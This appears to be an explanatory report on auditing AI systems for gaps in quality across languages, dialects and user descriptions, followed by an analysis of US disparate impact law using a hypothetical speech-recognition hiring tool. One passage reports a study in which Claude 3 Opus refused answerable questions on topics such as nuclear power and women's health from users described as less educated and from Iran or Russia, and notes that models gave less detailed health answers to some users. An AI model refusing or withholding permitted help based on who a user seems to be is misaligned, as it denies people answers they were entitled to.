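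Each pair of prompts must also have the same meaning. Two fluent speakers can check a translation: one translates it back without seeing the original, and the other compares the result with the original. The model under test should not check the translations, because the audit is meant to find its mistakes. For medical messages, the auditor can follow Gourabathina and colleagues and keep only pairs for which doctors give the same advice. Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate how well 100 of their translations preserved the original meaning, and the average rating was 4.13 out of 5. That is good for a large experiment, but some of the prompts had probably changed in meaning.

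The auditor should send every prompt several times. If repeating the original message changes the advice in 6% of cases and adding typing errors changes it in 13%, only 7 percentage points are due to the typing errors.

Graders should see the answers in random order, without the prompts or any description of the user. They will still know which language an answer is in, so an audit across languages needs fluent graders for each language, all using the same checklist. A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may understand some languages less well. Its errors could make the gap between languages look larger or smaller than it is. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the automatic grader gave exactly the same score for missing information as the human graders on 82% of 230 answers. An auditor should report this agreement separately for each language.

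The results should stay in pairs. Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions in standard English and in a dialect, and takes the most common of several answers to each:

| | Dialect version correct | Dialect version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version correct | 150 | 24 |
| Standard version wrong | 6 | 20 |

The model answers 87% of the 200 questions correctly in standard English and 78% in the dialect. The 170 questions with the same result in both versions do not contribute to the gap. Of the other 30, the model got 24 right only in standard English and 6 right only in the dialect. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 700 audits. The auditor should report refusals in a separate table, because counting them as "wrong" answers would mix them with mistakes.

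### How to tell a competence gap from a learned preference

A paired audit can show that a gap exists, but the developer also needs to know the cause. More training text in a language may help a model that misunderstands the language, but it will not necessarily remove a stereotype about its speakers. The tests in the table help distinguish misunderstanding from stereotyping.

| Test | Competence gap | Learned preference |
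|---|---|---|
| Keep the question word for word and change only the user's description | Little or no gap | The gap remains |
| Ask the model to restate the message in standard English | The restatement has mistakes | The restatement is accurate |
| Compare easy and hard questions | The gap is larger on hard questions | The gap can appear on easy questions |
| Compare topics | Errors follow what the model knows | Refusals may cluster on topics linked to a stereotype |

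By these tests, Claude 3 Opus had a learned preference. The questions were the same for every user, and it could answer about 95% of them correctly, but it refused to answer some questions from less educated users from Iran and Russia, including ones about nuclear power, weapons and women's health. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested that training on human ratings may be the cause, because it could teach a model to withhold an answer from someone it might mislead. Llama 3-8B's results don't clearly fit either explanation, because its accuracy on science questions dropped for highly educated users with one set of biographies but not with the other.

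The low scores in languages with few resources are mainly evidence of a competence gap, because the models performed poorly without any description of the user. An accurate restatement of a question in Nepali doesn't prove a preference, because a model may understand the question but be unable to write a good answer in Nepali. The auditor can also ask for the answer in English. If the English answer is good and the Nepali one is poor, the problem is writing in Nepali.

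Language models can judge dialect writers more harshly because they misunderstand the dialect, because they have learned a stereotype, or both. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that bias grew when models were shown the standard version alongside the dialect text. This points to a stereotype, since the standard version should have reduced the bias if misunderstanding were the only cause. Haq and Saldías also cite research in which reward models, which score answers during training, tended to score text in African American English lower. A chatbot trained on those scores could learn the same preference even if it understood the dialect perfectly.

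The less detailed health answers are the hardest to classify. They were accurate, so misunderstanding of the questions is an unlikely cause. The models may have learned to give shorter explanations to people who seem to know less, and a developer could defend that as good communication. Xu and colleagues anticipated this defence by marking answers down only for missing substance, such as when to seek care, and not for simple wording. An auditor could test the defence further by showing both answers to people with little medical knowledge and asking what they would do next. The shorter answer would be a reasonable adaptation if they understood it better and made equally safe decisions, but it would put them at greater risk if it made them less likely to seek care when they needed it.

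## Applying the disparate impact test to a capability gap

A company whose software works worse for some people has usually not treated anyone differently on purpose. A disparate treatment claim would therefore tend to fail, because in US law such claims normally concern intentional discrimination. A disparate impact claim can challenge a neutral practice without proof of intent, but only where a statute provides for it. US employment law allows such claims but does not protect a child in front of a car, so the main example here is a hiring tool.

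### From Griggs to the 1991 statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. On the day the law took effect, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, began requiring workers to pass two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. The company had required a high school diploma since 1955. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer and former Biden White House official, notes that Black applicants met these requirements at much lower rates than white applicants because of past discrimination in the state's schools. The requirements also had little to do with the work. Juffras points out in *Anti-discrimination Law under the Second Trump Administration Part 2* that white employees hired without diplomas performed satisfactorily.

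In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the Black workers. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that Title VII also prohibits "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only if business necessity justified it, which meant it had to be related to job performance.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company with mostly nonwhite workers in its cannery jobs and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this contrast alone was not enough to prove the workers' case, and that they had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The Court also gave workers the burden of persuasion on whether the practice was justified. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact doctrine into Title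 VII and reversed the ruling on the burden of persuasion, but left the first ruling in place. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, gives the same account of what Congress changed.

A claim now has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
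2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court recognised a similar test in housing law. The Court stressed that claimants must prove causation and warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. Juffras notes that employment cases rely heavily on expert testimony and are not easy for workers to win.

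### A hiring tool that mishears some applicants

Suppose an insurer hires people to handle claims by phone. Applicants answer five questions on video, and a speech recogniser transcribes their answers. A language model then scores each transcript from 0 to 100 against a checklist of points a good answer should cover. The insurer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Nobody has given the tool any information about race.

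The recogniser makes more mistakes with Black applicants. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues found the same pattern in the five commercial systems they tested. One applicant says she would ask whether anyone was hurt, and the transcript reads "whether anyone was here". The language model gives her no credit for asking about injuries, and she scores 57.

The insurer's records cover 1,000 white and 400 Black applicants. An auditor has people correct every transcript, then reruns the language model on them with the same cutoff.

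| Transcripts | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 500 (50%) | 140 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Corrected by people | 520 (52%) | 196 (49%) | 0.94 |

### Which practice causes the disparity

The claimant must first show a disparity that is unlikely to be due to chance. According to Bains, courts typically require the probability of a chance result to be below 5%. The 15-point gap here has a z-statistic of 5.1, so the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about one in 3 million. The comparison must include only people who are qualified and available for the job. If the job required a licence, for example, the auditor would have to exclude applicants without one, whatever their race.

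The claimant then has to identify which practice to challenge. The recogniser makes the mistakes, but it doesn't reject anyone. The cutoff of 60 turns a low score into a rejection, but it would do little harm if the scores were right. Treating the insurer's decision to use the tool as the practice covers both, and is the most natural reading of a statute about practices that an employer uses.

A claimant cannot always challenge the tool as a whole. The 1991 statute lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice only if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This tool's elements can be separated, because the auditor replaced the transcripts and left everything else unchanged. A court could therefore expect the claimant to show that transcription is the source of the disparity. A model that scored video directly would be harder to separate into elements, which could make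 it easier to challenge as a whole.

Correcting the transcripts reduces the gap from 15 points to 3, which is strong evidence of causation. The remaining gap could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Differences in schooling or experience would have remained after the correction, so they cannot explain most of the original gap.

For this step, the claimant has to connect the errors to lost opportunities, so an audit that measured only word error rates would not be enough. A recogniser can mistranscribe one group's words twice as often without changing who gets an interview, if most of the mistakes fall on words that do not affect the score.

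A rejected applicant also can't run the better test alone, because the insurer or its supplier holds the recordings, the scoring model and the information about applicants' race that it requires. The applicant could point to published audits of the same recogniser, but would normally need to persuade a court that the claim was plausible before the insurer had to disclose its records.

### Why the four-fifths rule suits error rates badly

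For the first step, employers often use a simpler test called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths (0.80) of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The insurer's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold.

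The rule is only a rule of thumb. The Guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and courts can reach their own conclusions. The rule may also soon disappear from federal regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines.

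The rule compares success rates, so it is a poor test of a system that usually succeeds. The pedestrian detector in the earlier audit example detected 85% of children and 95% of adults. It would pass with a ratio of 0.89, although it missed children three times as often as adults.

A little algebra shows how much the rule tolerates. Let m_A be the miss rate for the group the system serves better, and m_B the miss rate for the other group. The system fails the rule only if

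(1 − m_B)/(1 − m_A) < 0.8

which rearranges to m_B > 0.2 + 0.8 × m_A.

| Miss rate for the better-served group | The other group's miss rate must exceed | Ratio of miss rates at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 24% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 20.8% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 20.08% | 201 |

The more accurate a system is for one group, the larger the relative gap in error rates it can have and still pass. A system that never missed anyone in one group could miss a fifth of the other and meet the test.

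Speech recognition comes close to the four-fifths threshold in practice. If every word without an error counts as a success, the error rates measured by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues imply success rates of 65% for Black speakers and 81% for white speakers, a ratio of 0.802. A supplier could report that such a recogniser passed the four-fifths rule even if the insurer using it invited Black applicants at 0.70 times the white rate.

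Applying the four-fifths rule to error rates would fail a system that missed 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another, a difference of one person in a thousand. An auditor should therefore apply it only to the kind of outcome it was written for, such as invitations to interview.

### Whether the tool measures what the job requires

At the second step, the insurer has to justify the practice. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) says the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to automated hiring tools.

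The insurer could defend the checklist by saying that claims handlers need to ask customers the right questions, so it makes sense to score applicants on whether they mention those questions. That is a good defence, but it does not explain why the insurer should score an applicant on words she never said.

A better defence is that handlers work by phone and have to speak clearly. But the recogniser's errors are weak evidence that customers would struggle to understand an applicant. The auditor could play a sample of recordings to ordinary listeners and ask them what each applicant said. If listeners understand Black and white applicants equally well, the recogniser's errors do not measure clarity on the phone.

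The Guidelines describe three ways to validate a selection procedure. An employer can show that scores correlate with important parts of job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test's content represents important parts of the job (content validity), or that the test measures a characteristic important to doing the job well (construct validity). The five interview questions might have content validity, since they resemble conversations with customers, but someone who reads only the questions would not notice the transcription errors.

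To test criterion-related validity, the insurer would compare the scores of people it hired with their later performance, and it should do this separately for each group. Suppose the correlation is 0.30 for white employees and 0.05 for Black employees. Because most of the employees are white, the overall correlation might look acceptable even though the scores barely predict how well Black employees will do.

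Such a study can't show how people who scored below 60 would have done, because the insurer has performance records only for those who scored at least 60. The insurer could partly address this by giving the same video interview to employees it hired before it bought the tool. If many good claims handlers scored below 60, they would be evidence against the cutoff, just as Duke Power's capable employees without diplomas were evidence against its diploma requirement.

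An audit can measure how well the scores predict performance, but it can't determine how strong the prediction must be. This is because the statute does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and the two sides of the current legal dispute interpret those terms very differently.

### Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists

Even if the insurer justifies the tool, the claimant can propose something better. Suppose the auditor tries three changes on the same 1,400 recordings.

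| Option | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ white rate | Interviews | Extra cost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present tool | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 640 | – |
| Another recogniser | 51% | 45% | 0.88 | 690 | None |
| People correct transcripts | 52% | 49% | 0.94 | 716 | $8 |
| Cutoff of 50 for everyone | 75% | 63% | 0.84 | 1,002 | None |

The claimant's best proposal is to switch to another recogniser that costs the same and makes fewer mistakes for both groups. Its scores should predict performance at least as well. The insurer would have 50 more people to interview, but it could avoid this by raising the cutoff slightly for everyone.

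Correcting the transcripts would reduce the disparity further, at a cost of $11,200 for the 1,400 applicants. Lowering the cutoff is the weakest proposal because the insurer would have to conduct 362 more interviews and the tool would still make transcription errors. The insurer could not lower the cutoff for Black applicants alone, because the 1991 statute bans different cutoff scores by race.

The auditor can measure each option's disparity and accuracy and estimate its price, but whether that price makes an alternative unsuitable is a legal question. The statute also requires proof that the insurer refused to adopt the alternative, which an audit report does not provide. A dated letter proposing the other recogniser, with the insurer's reply, would be better evidence of refusal.

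### Whether the test pushes employers to consider race

Critics argue that the doctrine causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent, because an employer that fears a lawsuit will watch its racial statistics and may adjust its decisions until the statistics look acceptable.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an exam that the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results, saying that it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have lost such a claim. Justice Scalia wrote in a separate opinion that disparate impact doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would eventually have to decide whether it was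 constitutional.

The insurer would be in a similar position to New Haven if it cancelled this year's results because too few Black applicants had passed. Replacing the recogniser before the next round is different because applicants would know the rules in advance, and the same rules would apply to everyone. The change would also correct a mistake about what applicants said, whereas *Ricci* did not involve misread answers.

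This makes the objection weaker for many capability gaps than for an ordinary test on which groups perform differently, but it still applies. To narrow the gap between groups, an insurer might choose a recogniser that makes more mistakes with everyone. It would then accept worse information about all its applicants for the sake of the racial statistics, which is what the critics expect the doctrine to encourage.

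### The Justice Department's three limits

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the US government on the law, developed this objection into an argument for narrowing the doctrine. The argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids purposeful discrimination but does not require equal results. According to the Office, nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that risks liability for such impacts is under pressure to make decisions by race. The Office concludes that since the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not pressure private employers to do so either.

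The Office argued that courts can avoid striking down Title VII by treating a disparate impact as evidence of probable intentional discrimination, rather than as a separate wrong. It relied partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

The Office set three limits:

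- **Business necessity is a low bar.** The employer has to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- **Causation is a high bar.** The claimant has to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and has to allege facts that make this plausible at the start of the case.
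- **An alternative must work just as well.** The claimant has to prove that it would reduce the disparity and be equally effective, including in cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails.

The third limit follows from the theory about intent. An employer that rejects a costlier alternative probably does so because of the cost. If it rejects an alternative with no drawbacks, the Office accepts that a court may suspect the disparity was part of the reason for the rejection.

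The Office also objected to the Guidelines' validation requirements, which include 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, and to the testing that precedes validation. Employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study the results by group, and the Office argued that this brings race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. That objection would also apply to the audit of the insurer's tool. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep running such tests.

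The opinion leaves age discrimination aside, because the Constitution does not treat distinctions by age as suspiciously as distinctions by race.

### The defenders' reply

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) answers that the doctrine never imposed liability for statistics alone. An employer whose practice produces a large disparity still wins if the practice is justified and no suitable alternative exists. An employer can therefore avoid liability by checking that its requirements predict good work, without counting anyone by race.

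Former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argued that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since the original text also bans practices that tend to deprive people of job opportunities. They pointed out that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that the majority had already reconciled the two parts of the statute. They also rejected the comparison with *Callais*, a case about drawing electoral districts by race, and said the Office had identified no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers into race-based decisions.

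The defenders' strongest argument is that the 1991 statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Presuming that most practices are job-related relieves the employer of much of that burden, which Congress had just moved back from workers to employers. The limit on alternatives has a similar weakness. The Office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule about equal cost, but the statute requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The Office can reply that four justices had already described a similar rule in 1988.

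The critics have a stronger argument about what the Supreme Court might do. The majority in *Ricci* expressly left the constitutional question open, and the Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that, without adequate safeguards, the doctrine could lead to racial quotas. Lower courts have to follow existing precedents, but the Supreme Court could narrow them.

### How the insurer's case would come out

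| Question | Established reading | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool cause the disparity? | Yes, mostly through transcription errors | Yes, on the same evidence |
| Is the tool justified? | Probably not, if its scores barely predict Black employees' performance | Probably yes, since scoring interview answers is a reasonable way to choose staff |
| Would another recogniser at the same price defeat the defence? | Yes, if the insurer refused it | Yes, but only if its cost and effectiveness are beyond reasonable debate |
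| Would correcting transcripts for $8 each defeat it? | Uncertain, because a court could consider the cost | No |

The claimant would probably win under the established reading and lose under the opinion. The two differ mainly at the second step, where the result depends on how the court describes the practice. If the practice is "scoring applicants' answers", the insurer easily meets the opinion's standard. If it is "rejecting applicants because of words they did not say", the claimant can argue that the practice has no plausible connection to the job and so fails even that standard.

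At the third step, the claimant has a chance under the opinion too, because they can point to the other recogniser. The insurer would probably reply that changing suppliers means new contracts, retraining and a risk of disruption. The Office would count those burdens, and the insurer would win if there were a credible dispute about them.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises employers, warns that those who rely on it do so at their own legal risk. A private claimant could still ask a judge to apply the established test, so the insurer would be unwise to assume the table's more lenient column applies to it.

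Replacing the recogniser could also carry a legal risk. The Office regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the insurer raised the cutoff to keep the number of interviews at 640, some white applicants who would have passed with the old recogniser might miss out, and one of them could sue. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider a related question in a dispute over admissions to selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). It will decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show that it disproportionately harmed their group. The ruling could affect employment cases, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. The insurer can reduce the risk by recording each recogniser's error rate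 on applicants' speech before it changes anything, since accuracy is a reason for the change unrelated to race.

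## Which discrimination laws reach a capability gap

In the United States, a pedestrian whom a driverless car fails to detect usually has no disparate impact claim, however much detection rates differ between groups. Congress has banned unjustified disparities only in particular fields, mainly employment, housing and credit, and none of the main bans covers a private company's car hitting someone in the street. Most of these laws also do not protect children as a group. An injured child's family could still bring an ordinary injury claim, which does not depend on whether the detector works better for other people.

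The three-step test matters only if the law covers the setting, protects the claimant's group, does not require proof of intent, and allows the claimant to sue.

### Whether the law covers the setting

Coverage depends on what a company uses a system for. The speech recogniser that misheard Black applicants falls under Title VII because the insurer used it in hiring. If a bank used the same recogniser to process loan applications by phone, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would apply instead. A landlord whose face recognition lock kept rejecting Black tenants would come under the Fair Housing Act, which covers the sale, rental and financing of homes and other housing-related activities, according to the US housing department (HUD, 2026). None of these laws would help someone who bought a voice assistant that could not understand her.

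Title VI of the Civil Rights Act came closest among US laws to covering harm on the street. It bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, so it would cover a city that ran driverless buses with a federal grant. Until June 2026, the Transportation Department's Title VI rules also prohibited unintended discriminatory effects. The department then announced that its rules "prohibit only intentional discrimination", according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The old rules would not have covered the gap between children and adults, because Title VI does not mention age, and they did not apply to a taxi company that took no federal money.

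US health care has its own discrimination rule, but the rule's main duty does not cover many capability gaps. The US health department adopted it in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A pulse oximeter has no such input, and neither does an X-ray model that receives only the image, so a hospital could do this search without examining either. The rule's general ban on discriminating through decision tools might still apply to them.

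### Whether the law protects the group

US age discrimination law was written mainly for older workers. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age, but only for applicants old enough to sign a contract. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on "familial status", which protects households with children. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers people of every age, but it applies only to programmes that receive federal money.

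Even for older people, protection is uncertain, because courts disagree on whether the federal ban on disparate impact by age covers job applicants as well as employees. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that it doesn't cover applicants. Workday made the same argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants allege that its hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reported. A 55-year-old applicant whose speech is transcribed wrongly by a recogniser can therefore bring this federal claim in Lin's court in northern California, but not in Chicago or Atlanta, where the appeals courts' rulings bind the judges.

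Disabled applicants have a more direct route. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not use a test that screens out a disabled person unless the test is job-related and necessary. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations, so an applicant with aphasia could ask the insurer to have a person listen to her answers. She would not need statistics about how the recogniser performs for other people with aphasia.

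Many groups in the pedestrian audits have no protection, because no discrimination statute lists posture or clothing. A claimant can sometimes connect an unlisted trait with a listed one. In June 2026, Lin let one applicant's disability claim proceed on the theory that Workday's tools penalised gaps in employment, which can result from medical leave. A Black speaker could similarly argue that poor recognition of African American English disadvantages Black people. Someone who got worse medical advice from a chatbot because their messages contained typing errors would find it much harder to name a protected group.

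### What the federal government has withdrawn

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* describes the order and the first responses to it. Federal agencies have since stopped bringing disparate impact cases and have deleted many of their own rules. But neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute, so the effect on a claimant depends on whether the ban comes from a statute or an agency rule.

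| Field | Source of the ban on unintended disparities | Federal change | What a private claimant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII itself, since 1991 | The EEOC stopped investigating these cases | The right to sue |
| Housing | The Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the Fair Housing Act | HUD proposed repealing its rules | The right to sue |
| Credit | An agency regulation and lower-court rulings | The agency removed the provisions in July 2026 | A disputed claim |
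| Federally funded programmes | Agency regulations under Title VI | Several agencies removed the provisions | Nothing, since private claimants never had this right |

**Employment.** The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact at the end of September 2025. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* (2025) reported that the agency was expected to send these claimants right-to-sue letters, which let them go to court themselves.

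On 30 June 2026 the EEOC withdrew two old documents about voluntary affirmative action, not disparate impact. They had explained when an employer could consider race or sex to remedy past discrimination or open up traditionally segregated jobs. Husch Blackwell notes that two Supreme Court decisions allowing some affirmative action plans still stand. The withdrawal hardly affects an employer that fixes a capability gap by buying a more accurate recogniser for everyone.

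The planned withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines matters more, because they contain the four-fifths rule and the standards for validating a test. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own hiring regulations in July 2026. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Constangy points out in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* that employers would lose a familiar framework but could still face the same claims.

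**Housing.** In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate impact rules and leave the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026)). According to Orrick's *State attorneys general oppose HUD proposal to rescind discriminatory effects standard* (2026), state attorneys general objected that this would confuse landlords and weaken deterrence, and that HUD had allowed only 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. Repeal would not end disparate impact claims, because the courts still recognise them, and Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their practices either way. The tenant with the faulty lock could still sue, though with less guidance on what each side has to prove.

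**Credit.** The federal change creates the most doubt for private claimants in this area. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 64,500 comments on its proposal to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB acknowledged that most comments opposed the change but adopted it in April 2026 (Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026)). The rule took effect on 21 July.

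The Act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. Twenty-one attorneys general argued in 2025 that the Act, properly read, does cover it (Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (2025)). Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could agree with the attorneys general despite the new rule. Advocacy groups and companies have already challenged the rule in court (Ballard Spahr's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026)). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a second lawsuit in October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Until the courts decide, a borrower whose words a bank's speech recogniser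 got wrong cannot be sure of having a claim.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

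These repeals left private claimants with no alternative, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could enforce Title VI's disparate impact rules. The Justice Department's repeal matters for face recognition because many police forces receive the department's grants. A Black man arrested after a false match can still sue for wrongful arrest or try to prove intentional discrimination. But he cannot use Title VI to challenge the software's higher false-match rate for Black people, and the department no longer has a rule that would let it bring that challenge for him.

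The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also given up these cases. In August 2026 it declared that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The commission had earlier acted on a capability gap in a setting that employment and housing laws do not cover. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents, and barred the company from using the technology for five years. It also accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system and prevent foreseeable harm to customers. That claim does not depend on a disparity, so the commission could still bring it against a careless deployer.

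### State laws on both sides

Several states have moved in the opposite direction.

| State | Does an unintended disparity count? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Rules on automated hiring tools in force since October 2025 |
| New York | Yes | Human Rights Law amended in December 2025 |
| New Jersey | Yes | Detailed rules issued in 2025 |
| Illinois | Yes, if an employer's use of AI has that effect | In force since January 2026 |
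| Texas | Not by itself | AI law in force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | The new AI law concerns notice instead | Takes effect in January 2027 |

New Jersey's rules could change the result of the insurer's case. An employer there has to support its practice with evidence, and Allen and Timko report that a claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative "even if it is not equally effective". Under the Justice Department's view of Title VII, the insurer could safely refuse to pay $8 per applicant for corrected transcripts, but a New Jersey court would have more freedom to expect it to pay.

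California gives employers a reason to look for gaps. Allen and Timko describe testing for bias as a defence there. Epstein Becker Green says more narrowly that agencies may consider evidence of testing, or its absence, when they judge a complaint. On that reading, the insurer would gain little from an audit if it found the recogniser's errors and changed nothing, but having no audit could count against it.

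In June 2026, Lin held that California's employment law may also cover Workday's tools when the job is outside the state, because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If that ruling stands, an applicant in Texas could sue a California supplier under California law.

Texas's own AI law would not help her. It bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" (quoted in the National Law Review), and disparate impact alone does not establish liability under it (Cooley's *AI in the Workplace US Legal Developments* (2025)). Capability gaps rarely involve such intent, so the law does not cover nearly all of the harm they cause. It would cover a developer that knew of a gap and kept the system because of whom it harmed, but evidence of that would be rare. The applicant could still bring a disparate impact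 claim under Title VII, which the Texas law does not displace.

Colorado came closest to requiring companies to look for capability gaps, then changed course. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to assess the risks of their systems and take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that making AI systems avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups compels speech and imposes the state's ideology on private companies. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal judge suspended enforcement.

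Colorado repealed the Act in May, before it ever applied. The replacement requires notice and disclosure when automated systems contribute to important decisions, but not risk management programmes or annual impact assessments. An employer can now tell applicants that it uses a speech recogniser without finding out how well it recognises their speech. Connecticut's new law is more useful to claimants on one point, because it prevents an employer from defending a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool made the decision.

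In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued joint guidance in response to the federal withdrawals. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office) describes disparate impact liability as a longstanding and constitutional tool, and argues that the president and federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress. It covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). By its own terms, the guidance creates no new rights, but it is useful in practice because it shows whom these officials are prepared to pursue. New Jersey did not sign it, so a state's absence from the list is a poor guide to its law.

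Congress could still override some state rules. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies use AI in particular settings, including employment, so the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects existing state employment laws to survive if the draft passes unchanged.

### Who may sue, and with what evidence

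Under Title VII, a rejected applicant first has to file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. After receiving a right-to-sue letter, she has 90 days to go to court. These steps are the same as before 2025, but the agency no longer investigates on her behalf, so she needs her own lawyer and statistical expert. A gap that deprives each applicant of one interview may not justify that expense unless many applicants sue together, as those in *Mobley* are doing on their age claim.

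Plaintiffs also need the supplier's data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in *Mobley* held that bias tests Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction may be confidential, but the underlying facts about how its tools performed are not. If other courts agree, an applicant might not be able to read the insurer's own audit, but her expert could repeat it using the recordings and scores.

State laws differ on who can sue. Illinois lets individuals bring claims through its Human Rights Commission, with penalties of up to $70,000 per violation for repeat offenders, according to the National Law Review. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas AI law.

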